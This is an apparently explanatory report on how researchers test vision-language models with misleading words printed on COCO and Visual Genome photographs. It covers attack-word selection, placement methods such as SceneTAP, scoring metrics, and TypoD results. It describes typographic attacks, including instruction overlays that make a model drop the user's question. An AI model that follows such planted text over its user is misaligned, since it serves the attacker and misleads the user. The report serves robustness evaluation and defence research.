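# Testing vision-language models with misleading text printed on COCO and Visual Genome photographs

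## What is a text overlay test, and what do COCO and Visual Genome supply?

A text overlay test measures how much words printed on a photograph change the answers of a vision-language model, which relates images to text. In the simplest version, a researcher takes a photograph of a cat, uses software to print the word "dog" on it, and asks the model which animal the picture shows. The right answer is still "cat", so a model that answers "dog" has followed the text instead of the picture. The researcher repeats this over hundreds or thousands of photographs and compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same photographs without the added word.

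Placing readable text in an image or a scene so that a model gives a wrong answer is generally called a typographic attack. To run one at scale, a researcher needs many photographs and a dependable record of what each shows. Many researchers take their photographs, directly or indirectly, from COCO and Visual Genome, two public collections that crowd workers labelled in the 2010s for quite different purposes.

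### How a model arrives at "dog"

A contrastive model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does not write an answer. It scores how well an image matches each text on a list that the user supplies. One neural network, the vision encoder, turns the pixels into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a second network turns each text into a vector of the same length. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, describe the training: the networks adjust until an image lies closer to its own caption than to other captions. Closeness here usually means the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

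similarity(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖),

where f(x) is the vector of image x and g(t) the vector of text t. The model's label is whichever text has the highest similarity. Suppose the clean photograph scores 0.28 against "an image of a cat" and 0.20 against "an image of a dog". Printing "dog" on the photograph alters some pixels, and with them f(x). If the two scores become 0.24 and 0.27, the label flips, although nothing about the cat has changed.

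Goh and colleagues described the effect in 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of the units inside CLIP. They found units that responded to the same subject whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. When they stuck a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A text overlay serves the same purpose, but software adds it to the image file, so a researcher can put any word on any number of pictures.

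A generative model such as LLaVA or GPT-4o writes its answer in words. LLaVA starts with a vision encoder that has the same structure as CLIP's. A learned mapping, called a projection layer, converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors and the user's question as input and produces the answer piece by piece. Papers often call such systems large vision-language models, or LVLMs. Free-text answers are hard to score (is "a cat, next to the word dog" right or wrong?), so researchers often give the model options to choose from. Cheng and colleagues added the line "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly" to each question.

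A picture that misleads CLIP may not mislead LLaVA to the same degree, even though the two kinds of model can share a vision encoder. Cheng and colleagues compared them on a photograph of a cat with "Dog" printed on it. CLIP, given only "dog" and "cat" as choices, failed to distinguish the animal from the word, while LLaVA partly succeeded. This one example doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the vision encoder alone does not determine the answer.

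### Labels and instructions

A label overlay is a wrong answer, such as "dog" on a cat, "7" on a photograph of four boats, or "red" next to a blue car. An instruction overlay is a command to do something other than the user's task, such as to ignore the question and write an advertisement for shoes.

Label overlays can mislead both contrastive and generative models. Instruction overlays are mainly a problem for generative models, because a contrastive model only ranks texts and has no task that a command could replace. The words of the command may still shift the image vector, as any printed words may. For a label overlay, the researcher checks whether the answer is wrong and whether it is the printed word, while for an instruction overlay, the researcher checks whether the model carried out the command, and the result may have nothing to do with the cat in the photograph. Some overlays fit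 both categories. "Answer dog" both names a wrong answer and gives an order, so a failure on it does not show which of the two caused it.

### What the two collections contain

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, a collection of 328,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site used mostly by amateurs. Lin and colleagues wanted cluttered everyday scenes, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame. The photographs show an average of 3.5 categories of object and 7.7 labelled objects. Only 10% show a single category, compared with more than 60% in ImageNet, an older and larger collection for image classification.

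Eight crowd workers searched each COCO photograph for 91 categories of object, chosen so that a four-year-old would recognise them. Eight workers then marked where each object was, one traced its outline, and three to five others judged the tracing. This produced 2.5 million labelled objects. The team also added five written captions to each photograph.

For an overlay test, the object outlines matter less than how thoroughly the workers searched each photograph. They went through all the categories, so the labels record which are absent as well as which are present. A researcher can therefore print "dog" on a cat photograph with fair confidence that no dog is in it. Lin and colleagues estimate that eight workers together catch over 99% of the categories in the photographs. A later section covers the faults that remain.

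COCO's 2014 release has outlines for only 80 of its 91 object categories. The team dropped the other eleven, including street signs, because they were ambiguous and hard to label, so the object labels are little help in finding text that was already in a scene. The team also planned to publish labels for the 82,783 training and 40,504 validation photographs, but not for the 40,775 test photographs. Anyone who needs the official labels therefore has to use photographs that developers can also use to train their models.

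Visual Genome covers fewer photographs than COCO but in much more detail. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes 108,249 photographs annotated by more than 33,000 crowd workers. Workers drew boxes around parts of each picture and described each part in a phrase, such as "man jumping over a fire hydrant". From these phrases, other workers extracted the objects, their attributes (the hydrant is yellow) and the relationships between them (the man jumps over the hydrant). Together these form a scene graph, a network that links each object to its attributes and to other objects. An average photograph has 42 described regions, 21 objects, 18 relationships and 17 question-answer pairs. The paper gives the average number of attributes as 16, 18 and 21 in different places.

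This detail widens the choice of attack words, the misleading words printed on the image. A researcher can use COCO's categories to choose a wrong object, and Visual Genome's attributes, most often colours, to choose a wrong colour for a particular object. Visual Genome's photographs range from 72 to 1,280 pixels wide, with an average of 500, so a word of fixed size can cover much of one photograph and very little of another. Many also seem to contain writing already, since Krishna and colleagues list "sign" among the common words in the region descriptions.

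The number of photographs that Visual Genome and COCO share depends on which COCO images are counted. Krishna and colleagues took all 108,249 Visual Genome images from the intersection of COCO's 328,000 photographs with YFCC100M, a database of 100 million Flickr images, so by that count all of Visual Genome is in COCO. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that about 51,000 Visual Genome images are also in COCO's captions dataset. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) has a separate group for images found only in Visual Genome.

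The figures are probably compatible. The 2014 captions dataset has about 123,000 training and validation photographs, well under half of COCO's 328,000, and the other 57,000 or so Visual Genome photographs would then be in the rest of COCO. A little under half of Visual Genome duplicates photographs in the captioned COCO files. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention* handled this overlap by keeping each shared photograph in the same split, training or test, in both datasets.

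### The question sets in between

An object label supports only questions about what the picture shows. Researchers who want to test counting, colours or reasoning usually borrow an existing question set. These sets often use photographs from COCO, which remains the most popular source for questions about single images, according to the survey *From Image to Language* (2023).

VQAv2 is the largest of the datasets that concern this report. With its first version, models could often guess the answer from the wording of the question without using the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) addressed this by pairing every question with two similar images that have different answers. This is useful for overlay work because testing whether text overrides the picture makes little sense if the model was not using the picture.

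A-OKVQA questions require common sense or outside knowledge. In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) chose COCO because its scenes are cluttered and many existing models already work with it, and they kept only photographs with more than three objects. They discarded 37,687 candidate questions, 60% of those that qualified workers wrote. Some were discarded because an existing model already answered them correctly, and others because reviewers thought them too easy or too similar. Each remaining question comes with four options, which gives a text overlay test three plausible wrong answers to print on the photograph.

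*Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) is named after seven question words, from "what" to "which", and takes its questions from the Visual Genome project. For most question types, crowd workers who had not seen the photograph wrote the three wrong options. The answers to "which" questions are boxes in the picture, and a printed word cannot easily name a box, so the other six types suit label overlays better. One published example asks where a driver will go after turning right, with numbered roads as the options. The answer is presumably on a road sign, so a model that ignored all text in images would fail this question even without an attack.

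*TallyQA* (Acharya, Kafle and Kanan, 2018) contains only counting questions, some newly written and others imported from VQAv2 and Visual Genome. It separates simple questions ("How many dogs?") from complex ones ("How many dogs are eating?"), which require more than detecting the objects. The training questions use photographs from both COCO and Visual Genome. The test photographs all come from Visual Genome, and none appears in TallyQA's own training set.

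| Question set | Questions | Photographs | Form of the answer | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 1.1 million | COCO | free text | *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention* |
| A-OKVQA | 24,903 | 23,692 from COCO | one of four options, or free text | Schwenk and colleagues |
| Visual7W | 327,939 | 47,300 in both COCO and Visual Genome | one of four options | Zhu and colleagues |
| TallyQA | 287,907 | COCO and Visual Genome for training, Visual Genome for testing | whole number | Acharya and colleagues |

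An overlay test can thus use COCO photographs without having COCO in its name. TypoD, the test set of Cheng and colleagues, takes questions from A-OKVQA, Visual7W, TallyQA and other sources. Two overlay tests that use different question sets may still share photographs, which would make agreement between their results weaker evidence than it looks.

### Neighbouring tests

Researchers have long attacked image models with noise that people cannot see. The attacker replaces the image x with x + δ, where δ is a pattern of pixel changes, each below a limit ε, and usually computes δ to increase the model's error. A text overlay, by contrast, is visible, and making one requires no computation on the model. There is no obvious reason why a defence that removes faint noise would also work against legible text.

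*RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of test, based on edited captions. It tests models that match images with captions, using COCO's test photographs. It changes one word in a caption, for example so that a woman beside a tram holds a red gun instead of a red umbrella, and adds the false caption to the candidates alongside the true ones. The share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first fell from 81.9% to 48.4% for BLIP, and from 66.1% to 37.6% for an older model, VSE∞.

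Part of that fall follows from the design. Extra wrong captions can lower such a score but never raise it. Park and colleagues also chose which noun to replace by removing each one in turn, measuring how far the caption's vector moved, and picking a noun whose removal moved it least. The false captions' vectors therefore had a good chance of being close to those of the true ones. Even so, a model that scores a caption naming a gun above one naming an umbrella in plain view has made an error that a person would not.

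RoCOCO also includes images that Park and colleagues altered by blending in a second photograph or pasting a patch of one over the original. These changes are as visible as a text overlay, but they contain no deliberate message. The caption half of the test leaves the photograph unchanged and puts the misleading word in the text that the model has to rank. A poor score there means that the model overlooks a false word in a caption, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow a false word printed on the photograph. Testing that requires changing the picture while keeping the question and the options the same.

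## How is an annotated photograph turned into a robustness test?

Printing "dog" on a photograph of a cat involves several decisions, each of which can change the model's score considerably. The researcher chooses a photograph, a question and its correct answer, then picks an attack word and checks that it is false of the picture. The researcher also chooses the font, size, opacity, colour and position of the letters. Software then draws the letters on a copy of the file, and the original is kept as the clean image. The model answers the same question about both images, and the researcher scores the answers.

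### The photograph and the question

Researchers decide early whether to keep photographs that the model gets wrong even without added text. In a preliminary experiment for *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) left them out by using 100 VQAv2 questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly, so every error under attack was a change from right to wrong.

Keeping only the photographs that a model answers correctly before the text is added makes models harder to compare. A second model would get different questions right, so the two models' scores would cover different photographs. The selection also keeps lucky guesses, since a model that guesses between two options is right half the time, and even a harmless change to the image may turn some of those guesses into errors. It is safer to keep every photograph and record whether the model answered the original correctly. The researcher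 can then report results for both the full set and the initially correct part.

### The attack word

The simplest attack word is a random wrong answer, which Cheng and colleagues used in TypoD. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) argue that picking words at random misses stronger attacks. For instance, a random dog breed may not be the one a model most easily confuses with a golden retriever.

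In a self-generated attack, models choose the misleading words. In the class-based version, a model names the class most similar to the true one. In the descriptive version, GPT-4V suggests a wrong class and a sentence that makes it more believable. For one old-looking car, the wrong class was "Audi" and the sentence described the car as an old design reworked for modern times.

Qraitem and colleagues tested four models on photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food, not on COCO. The table shows some of the models' accuracies, in percent.

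| Text added to the photograph | Average of four models | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 72.7 | 50.8 |
| Random class | 36.4 | 66.0 | 27.3 |
| Most similar class, chosen by CLIP's vision encoder | 25.9 | 38.9 | 18.3 |
| Class and sentence suggested by GPT-4V | 19.7 | 31.8 | 9.9 |

GPT-4V would have looked fairly safe if the test had used only random words. Each question offered the true class and the wrong classes from all the attacks, so the answer options do not explain the difference between attacks. It also means that a wrong answer was not necessarily the printed word.

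The descriptive attack changes both the class and the amount of text, so Qraitem and colleagues also tried sentences written for other photographs. Adding one of these sentences to the class name made almost no difference for GPT-4V, but the other models did worse. For them, part of the effect seems to come from the extra text, whether or not it fits the picture.

Cao and colleagues sorted attack words by whether they suit the question and whether they suit the picture. For the question "What is on this left wrist?", "Jessica" suits neither, "bench" suits only the picture, "tattoo" suits only the question, and "bracelet" suits both. Words that suited both misled LLaVA-1.5 most often, and words that suited neither misled it least often. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) similarly grades attack words by how close they are to the true object in a hierarchy of categories.

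*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), a study of defences, used nearly the same four types and found what looks like the opposite. Among texts relevant to the question, those also relevant to the image left accuracy 10 to 12 points higher than those that were not. The definitions probably account for this. Cao and colleagues considered only wrong answers, whereas Lu and colleagues count a text as relevant to the image if the picture supports it, so a text relevant to both may well point towards the right answer.

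### Checking that the word is false

An attack word has to be a wrong answer to the question being asked. If a bench stands in the background, "bench" is still a wrong answer to a question about what is on someone's wrist, but it would be a right answer to "Which object is in the picture?". For object questions, COCO's record of absent categories is usually enough to show that a word is wrong. Colours are harder because annotators may disagree about whether a towel is white or grey.

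Misleading words written by a model need more care because, when a question is open-ended, they are sometimes acceptable answers too. SceneTAP's planning model, for example, receives the correct answer and must produce a plausible alternative. If that alternative is also acceptable, the model under test loses a point for a reasonable answer. To reduce this risk, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, had one person check each item and then a second answer its question without seeing the recorded answer. The team resolved any disagreement.

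### Drawing the word

Faint or tiny letters make a weak test because the model may be unable to read them. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried a range of sizes, opacities, colours and positions before choosing one combination for TypoD. Large letters in the middle of the picture may hide what the question is about. If the word covers a car's badge, the model may misname the car only because it can't see the badge.

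Qraitem and colleagues avoided covering the scene by printing the text on white strips added above and below the photograph. Many models resize their input, though, so the strips may shrink the photograph. A fair clean image for comparison would have the same strips, left empty. Waseda and colleagues placed their attack words where they wouldn't cover writing already in the scene.

The position of the word relative to the object also seems to matter. Cao and colleagues moved one word across a photograph in steps of 10 pixels and measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5 favoured the wrong answer over the right one at each position. The word "gray" had the most effect near the white towel the question was about, and "plate" had the most effect near the snake the model had to identify. These are only two photographs, and a word placed on an object also covers part of it.

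SceneTAP builds on this observation. GPT-4o receives the photograph, the question and the correct answer, and proposes a wrong answer of one to three simple words. Segmentation software divides the photograph into numbered regions, and GPT-4o picks one close to the object in question. It then reviews its choice, avoiding places where the text would hide the relevant detail and favoring surfaces that might carry writing, such as walls, signs and T-shirts. TextDiffuser, an image generator, then adds the text to the scene. In one example, "veggies" appears on the wall above an ice-cream freezer.

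Cao and colleagues compared SceneTAP with text placed in the centre and in the margin. On two-option questions from TypoD, the average error rate of four models was 12.4% without added text, 26.5% with marginal text, 29.1% with central text and 44.3% with SceneTAP. On object recognition, however, central text misled LLaVA-1.5 slightly more often than SceneTAP did (43.8% against 39.4%). The averages deserve some caution because, in each of the four conditions, the published results for MiniGPT-v2 are the same for colours as for counting, which looks like a copying error.

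A further experiment on LLaVA-1.5 added SceneTAP's components one at a time. Planned wording strengthened the attack on open questions but not on two-option ones, where the wrong answer is fixed in advance. Placing the word near the relevant object strengthened it on both, and so did painting the word in with TextDiffuser. The gain from TextDiffuser is hard to interpret because an image generator may alter the area around the letters, so some of the errors could come from a changed picture. Having the same generator paint a neutral word in the same place would show whether they do.

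Cao and colleagues also printed some of the words, stuck them up in real scenes and photographed the result. The paper presents four such cases, which show that the attack can work with physically printed text but are too few to show how often it does.

### The form of the answer

With two options, such as "cat" and "dog", the only wrong answer is the attack word. This makes scoring easy, but the researcher can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model followed the printed word or guessed. With four options, the researcher can see whether errors concentrate on the attack word or also fall on the other two wrong answers. In either format, the attack word appears in both the picture and the list of options, and this match may make the model more likely to choose it.

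Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but the researcher needs a rule for scoring them. The usual rule for VQAv2 compares the model's answer with those of ten people and gives a third of a point for each match, up to one point. This rule does not distinguish an answer that repeats the attack word from any other wrong answer. Waseda and colleagues therefore score an open answer by its closeness in meaning to the true object minus its closeness to the attack word.

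### Four versions of the same photograph

If a model's accuracy falls after researchers print "dog" on photographs of cats, the word's meaning may have misled the model, the letters may have covered the cats' faces, or the model may handle any photograph with writing on it badly. Researchers separate these explanations by testing up to four versions of each photograph.

| Text on the cat photograph | Explanation that this version can rule out |
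|---|---|
| None | The model could not answer the question anyway |
| Irrelevant, such as "Tuesday" | Any writing causes the errors, by covering the cat or cluttering the picture |
| Correct: "cat" | Any animal name causes the errors, or the model rejects whatever the text names |
| Misleading: "dog" | Printed text has no effect on the model's answers |

The irrelevant text should have the same size, style and position as the misleading text. Lu and colleagues came close to this by editing the attack text inside images from three earlier test sets, including those of Cao and Qraitem. On 600 attacked images, two models averaged 57.1% accuracy, against 88.9% on the clean versions. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. That figure is an average over edits that included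 neutral words, gibberish and a blank patch over the text, so it does not isolate the effect of an irrelevant word. In a larger test with 1,810 questions, Lu and colleagues used words irrelevant to both the question and the image, and accuracy again came close to the clean level.

*Cure or Poison?* (2025), which placed instructions inside images, supports the same conclusion. Its control groups scored almost the same as the baseline, so a changed layout could not explain the effect of the text.

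Including correct text helps detect a model that has learned to reject anything written on the screen. Such a model would look robust if every overlay were false. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study of text printed on video, therefore includes true overlays, false overlays and videos without added text. Its test set has 6,057 samples, but it compares the three conditions side by side in only the 389 groups that contain all three.

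Apart from their truth, the correct and misleading texts should be as similar as possible. *Words or Vision* (2025), which studies more generally how models weigh text against images, describes a prompt that makes a model write a correct and a wrong description with similar sentence structure. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to labels on photographs, some of which came from COCO. They used an image generator to add a sentence such as "This is a truck" to a picture of a car, then replace it with "This is a car" in the same style and place.

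Across 47 models and several kinds of task, average accuracy was 85.2% when the two sources of information agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. For labels naming objects, the difference was 20 to 24 points. This report doesn't call these differences accuracy gaps, because the comparison has no version without text. They may include help from correct labels as well as harm from misleading ones. For example, a hypothetical model might score 80% without text, 90% with the correct label and 65% with the wrong one. The difference between the labels would be 25 points, but the misleading label would have caused only 15 of them.

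### Accuracy below chance

If the added text only keeps a model from telling what the picture shows, the model has to guess, and with k options in random order a guess is right 1/k of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall to 50% with two options or 25% with four, but no further. A model that scores lower is choosing wrong answers more often than guessing would, so something must be steering it towards them.

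A simple model of the answers makes this exact. Let s be the share of answers that come from the picture and f the share that follow the attack word, and let the remaining answers be even guesses. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s − f)/k.

If f is zero, accuracy cannot fall below 1/k. Rearranging gives a minimum for the share that follows the word:

f ≥ 1 − k × accuracy.

If a model scores 30% on questions with two options, for example, at least 40% of its answers must have followed the printed word. The researcher still has to allow for chance, since 1,000 random guesses between two options will usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%. The order of the options also has to be random, because a model that tends to choose option A could otherwise appear to be following the text.

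Wang and colleagues observed this pattern in difficult versions of two classic psychological tests, with images such as the word "purple" in orange letters. Smaller models scored at chance whether or not the cues conflicted, so they apparently could not do the task at all. Larger models scored above chance when the cues agreed and below chance when they conflicted. The test used generated images of words and symbols, so the results illustrate the argument better than they predict performance on COCO photographs.

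A model can score above chance and still often follow the attack word if it answers enough other questions from the picture. With four options or open answers, the researcher can count how often the model gives the attack word.

### The scores

For photograph i, let cᵢ be 1 if the clean answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let aᵢ be the same for the attacked image. Let wᵢ be 1 if the answer under attack is the attack word, and 0 otherwise. With N photographs, the two accuracies are

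C = Σcᵢ / N (clean) and A = Σaᵢ / N (attacked),

and the three common measures of harm are

accuracy gap = 100 × (C − A), in percentage points,

relative drop = 100 × (C − A) / C, in percent,

attack success rate = 100 × Σcᵢwᵢ / Σcᵢ, in percent.

This version of the success rate includes only photographs that the model got right without the misleading text. Other versions differ in which photographs they include and which errors they count.

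In an invented example, a model answers four-option questions about 1,000 clean photographs and gets 950 right. When misleading text is added, 330 of those 950 answers switch to the attack word and 40 go wrong in some other way. Of the 50 answers that were wrong at first, 20 become right, perhaps because the added text shifted a guess. The model now has 950 − 330 − 40 + 20 = 600 right answers.

| Measure, for the same invented answers | Calculation | Result |
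|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy | 600 / 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Accuracy gap | 95.0 − 60.0 | 35.0 points |
| Relative drop | 35.0 / 95.0 | 36.8% |
| Success rate: attack word, initially correct images | 330 / 950 | 34.7% |
| Success rate: any error, initially correct images | 370 / 950 | 38.9% |
| Success rate: any error, all images | 400 / 1,000 | 40.0% |

A paper could truthfully summarise these answers as 35%, 37%, 39% or 40%. An attack with a 40% success rate in one paper is therefore not necessarily stronger than an attack with a 35% success rate in another. Readers can compare the two only if both papers also publish the clean accuracy and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

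Under the descriptive attack tested by Qraitem and colleagues, GPT-4V fell from 72.7% to 31.8% and LLaVA-1.5 from 50.8% to 9.9%. Both lost 40.9 points, but the relative drop is 56% for GPT-4V and 81% for LLaVA-1.5. Qraitem and colleagues write that GPT-4V lost 41% of its performance and LLaVA-1.5 lost 80%, which compares GPT-4V's drop in points with LLaVA-1.5's relative drop. GPT-4V's relative drop is still smaller, but by less than their comparison suggests.

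The success rates reported by Cao and colleagues need a different correction. They define success as the model giving the attack word as its answer, but on open questions about driving they report a 65.6% success rate for LLaVA-1.5 with no attack, so the figure seems to count every wrong answer. With text in the margin the rate was 64.9%, so the attack had no effect despite its apparently high success rate. Subtracting the no-attack rate gives the accuracy gap, which is the fairer basis for comparison.

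SceneTAP also averages this error rate with a naturalness score, for which GPT-4o judges on ten criteria how well the text fits the scene. On object recognition, SceneTAP caused GPT-4o to err on only 7.8% of photographs, but the combined score was 27.5 out of 100. Most of that comes from naturalness, so the combined score is a poor guide to how often a model fails.

Tests of defences require two more measures. Lu and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of attack-induced errors that a defence corrects, and the harm rate as the share of correct answers under attack that the defence turns into errors. In the invented example, a defence could correct up to 370 errors and spoil up to 600 correct answers. The net change in accuracy alone would not show how many answers the defence corrected and how many it spoiled.

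### What pairing adds

Using the same photographs with and without the text prevents differences in the photographs' original difficulty from affecting the comparison. Pairing also reduces the uncertainty due to chance, by an amount that depends on how many answers change when the text is added.

Let b be the number of answers that go from right to wrong and d the number that go from wrong to right. The accuracy gap as a fraction is (b − d)/N, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of photographs to another, is

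√(b + d − (b − d)²/N) / N.

In the invented example, b is 370 and d is 20, so the gap is 35 points, with a 95% margin of about 3.2 points either way. Two separate sets of 1,000 photographs with the same accuracies would give a margin of 3.3 points. Pairing narrows the margin only slightly here because the model got almost every clean photograph right, so its clean answers barely help predict which photographs will fail under attack.

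Pairing helps much more when the effect is small. In another invented example, a model gets 600 of 1,000 clean photographs right, and the text turns 45 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. The margin of error would be 4.3 points with separate photographs, which is compatible with no effect, but it is only 1.5 points with paired photographs, so the effect is clear.

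McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the answers that changed. If the text had no systematic effect, the 60 changed answers should split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tries. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), which compares models' behaviour when they are given the same scene as an image or as text, uses this test with a correction for the number of models.

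Answers to several questions about one photograph are not independent evidence, because a word that misleads the model on one question may mislead it on the others. For its pooled result, *Read, Then Shade?* therefore estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole scenes, with all their answers, instead of single answers. An overlay test built on VQAv2 can resample whole photographs in the same way. If 1,000 questions come from 300 photographs, the margin of error may be considerably wider than it would be for 1,000 independent questions.

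## What happened when wrong answers were printed on the photographs?

Cheng and colleagues presented TypoD at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024 and described it as the largest typographic test set to date. It prints labels on images and asks four kinds of question, about objects, colours, numbers and everyday knowledge. On the object images, which come from ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 named the right object in 97.8% of the clean images but only 35.6% of the same images with a wrong name printed on them. On the COCO photographs in the small version of TypoD, the model's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 45.7%.

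### Where TypoD's images come from

The small version of TypoD, TypoD-B, has about 1,570 images, and the large version, TypoD-L, has 20,000. In both, the printed text is a wrong answer picked at random.

| Task | Source in the small version | Images in the small version | Source added in the large version | Printed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ImageNet | 500 | none | another ImageNet category |
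| Colours | DAQUAR, a set of indoor scenes | 195 | Visual7W | another colour |
| Counting | CountBench, images of two to ten objects | 380 | TallyQA | another number |
| Reasoning | A-OKVQA | 497 | none | another of the question's options |

The image counts in the table are a reconstruction. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Xiao and Xu (2024), *Typographic Attacks in Large Multimodal Models Can be Alleviated by More Informative Prompts*, gives 500, 200, 400 and 500. Cao and colleagues later reran the small version for SceneTAP, and most of their percentages fit 500, 195, 380 and 497 images. These add up to 1,572, the number of SceneTAP images Lu and colleagues used.

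The earlier version of the paper lists only ImageNet, DAQUAR, CountBench and A-OKVQA as sources, and its results are nearly the same as the final ones for TypoD-B, the small version of the dataset. Visual7W and TallyQA were therefore most likely added in the large version. If so, a little under a third of the small version comes from COCO, all through A-OKVQA. The large version has more photographs from COCO and Visual Genome, through Visual7W and TallyQA.

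### How the look of the letters changed the result

Cheng and colleagues varied the text's size, opacity, colour and position one at a time before settling on one style. The table shows percentage accuracy at five letter sizes for the object images and for the COCO photographs in the reasoning task.

| Letter size | LLaVA-1.5, objects | LLaVA-1.5, reasoning | InstructBLIP, objects | InstructBLIP, reasoning |
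|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 81.2 | 87.7 | 97.6 | 84.7 |
| 6 pixels | 61.0 | 83.3 | 97.4 | 84.3 |
| 9 pixels | 47.6 | 56.7 | 94.8 | 81.9 |
| 12 pixels | 42.6 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 64.6 |
| 15 pixels | 40.0 | 48.5 | 62.2 | 54.1 |

On the COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 lost little accuracy with letters of up to 6 pixels, then almost 27 points between 6 and 9 pixels. InstructBLIP, another generative model, was barely affected until the letters reached 12 pixels. Image resolution, rather than greater resistance to misleading text, may explain the difference. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, and if InstructBLIP's takes smaller ones, shrinking the photographs to fit may make small letters illegible.

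LLaVA-1.5 also made more mistakes as the text became more opaque. It recognised 97.6% of objects when the text was at 20% opacity, 50.8% at 60% and 39.6% when it was fully opaque. On the COCO photographs, even the faintest text lowered its accuracy from 88.3% to 78.9%.

The paper's summary of these experiments doesn't match its detailed results. The summary reports a loss of 11 points for 6-pixel letters and 16.6 points for text at 20% opacity. In the detailed results, the 11-point loss is for text at 40% opacity and the 16.6-point loss is for 3-pixel letters. Six-pixel letters lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on objects by 36.8 points, while text at 20% opacity hardly lowered it.

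To test whether the word's position mattered, Cheng and colleagues divided each image into a four-by-four grid. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects was lowest, at 39.2%, when the word was just below and to the right of the centre, and highest, at 63.4%, when it was in the bottom right corner. The word had a weaker effect in all four corners than in the four central cells. InstructBLIP's accuracy varied much less, from 62.8% to 70.6%. On the COCO photographs, accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 62.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 47.4% to 54.4% for InstructBLIP.

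The colour of the letters changed accuracy on objects by about 21 points for each model. White was among the most misleading colours for objects and reasoning, but black was more misleading for counting. LLaVA-1.5 counted correctly in 24.2% of images with black numbers and 38.7% with white numbers. Many of the counting images may have pale backgrounds, on which white numbers are hard to see.

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues used fully opaque white letters of 15 pixels, placed in the second row and second column of the grid. These fixed settings make the results easier to reproduce, but the attack isn't equally strong in every task. The counting results would probably have been worse with black letters.

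The four preliminary experiments show roughly how precise the results are. Each varied one property of the text, and one of the values it tried was the one used in the main test. With that value, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects was 40.0%, 39.6%, 38.6% and 47.2%, compared with 35.6% in the main test. The other properties of the text may have differed between the experiments. Even so, a difference of a few points between two settings should not carry much weight.

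### Accuracy by task

The next table gives accuracies in percent and accuracy gaps in percentage points. "Small" and "large" refer to the two versions of TypoD.

| Task and version | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, attacked | Gap | InstructBLIP, clean | InstructBLIP, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, small | 97.8 | 35.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 66.4 | 31.4 |
| Objects, large | 97.9 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 97.9 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
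| Colours, small | 89.5 | 59.5 | 30.0 | 86.8 | 59.5 | 27.3 |
| Colours, large | 89.2 | 72.0 | 17.2 | 79.0 | 61.7 | 17.3 |
| Counting, small | 74.4 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 84.2 | 58.4 | 25.8 |
| Counting, large | 88.6 | 62.1 | 26.5 | 85.6 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Reasoning, small | 88.3 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 83.3 | 59.4 | 23.9 |
| Reasoning, large | 94.8 | 54.1 | 40.7 | 84.6 | 58.1 | 26.5 |

Printed wrong answers substantially lowered accuracy in every task. Each question in the small version has two options, the right answer and the printed one, so guessing would give about 50%, but LLaVA-1.5 scored only 35.6% on objects. If the options were in random order, the formula in the previous section gives a minimum of 28% for the share of these images in which it followed the printed word. For counting, the minimum is 20%.

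For the COCO photographs, accuracy alone is weaker evidence that LLaVA-1.5 followed the printed word. Its score of 45.7% on 497 questions is just inside the range that random guessing would usually give, 45.6% to 54.4%. But the model got 88.3% right without the text, and a word in 15-pixel letters is unlikely to hide the relevant part of almost every photograph. It is more plausible that the model followed the word in many photographs and the picture in the others than that it guessed.

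### The totals

The paper's overall scores are simple averages across tasks, so each task counts equally however many images it has. For LLaVA-1.5 on the small version, the four gaps average 42.3 points, as the paper reports. The overall clean accuracy is given as 87.3%, which may be a misprint, because the average is 87.5%. Weighting each image equally would raise the gap to about 45 points, because the object task has the most images and the largest gap.

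The totals for the large version cannot be correct averages of the four task scores. The paper gives LLaVA-1.5 an overall clean accuracy of 82.3%, but its lowest task score is 88.6%. InstructBLIP's total, 75.7%, is also below its lowest task score, 79.0%.

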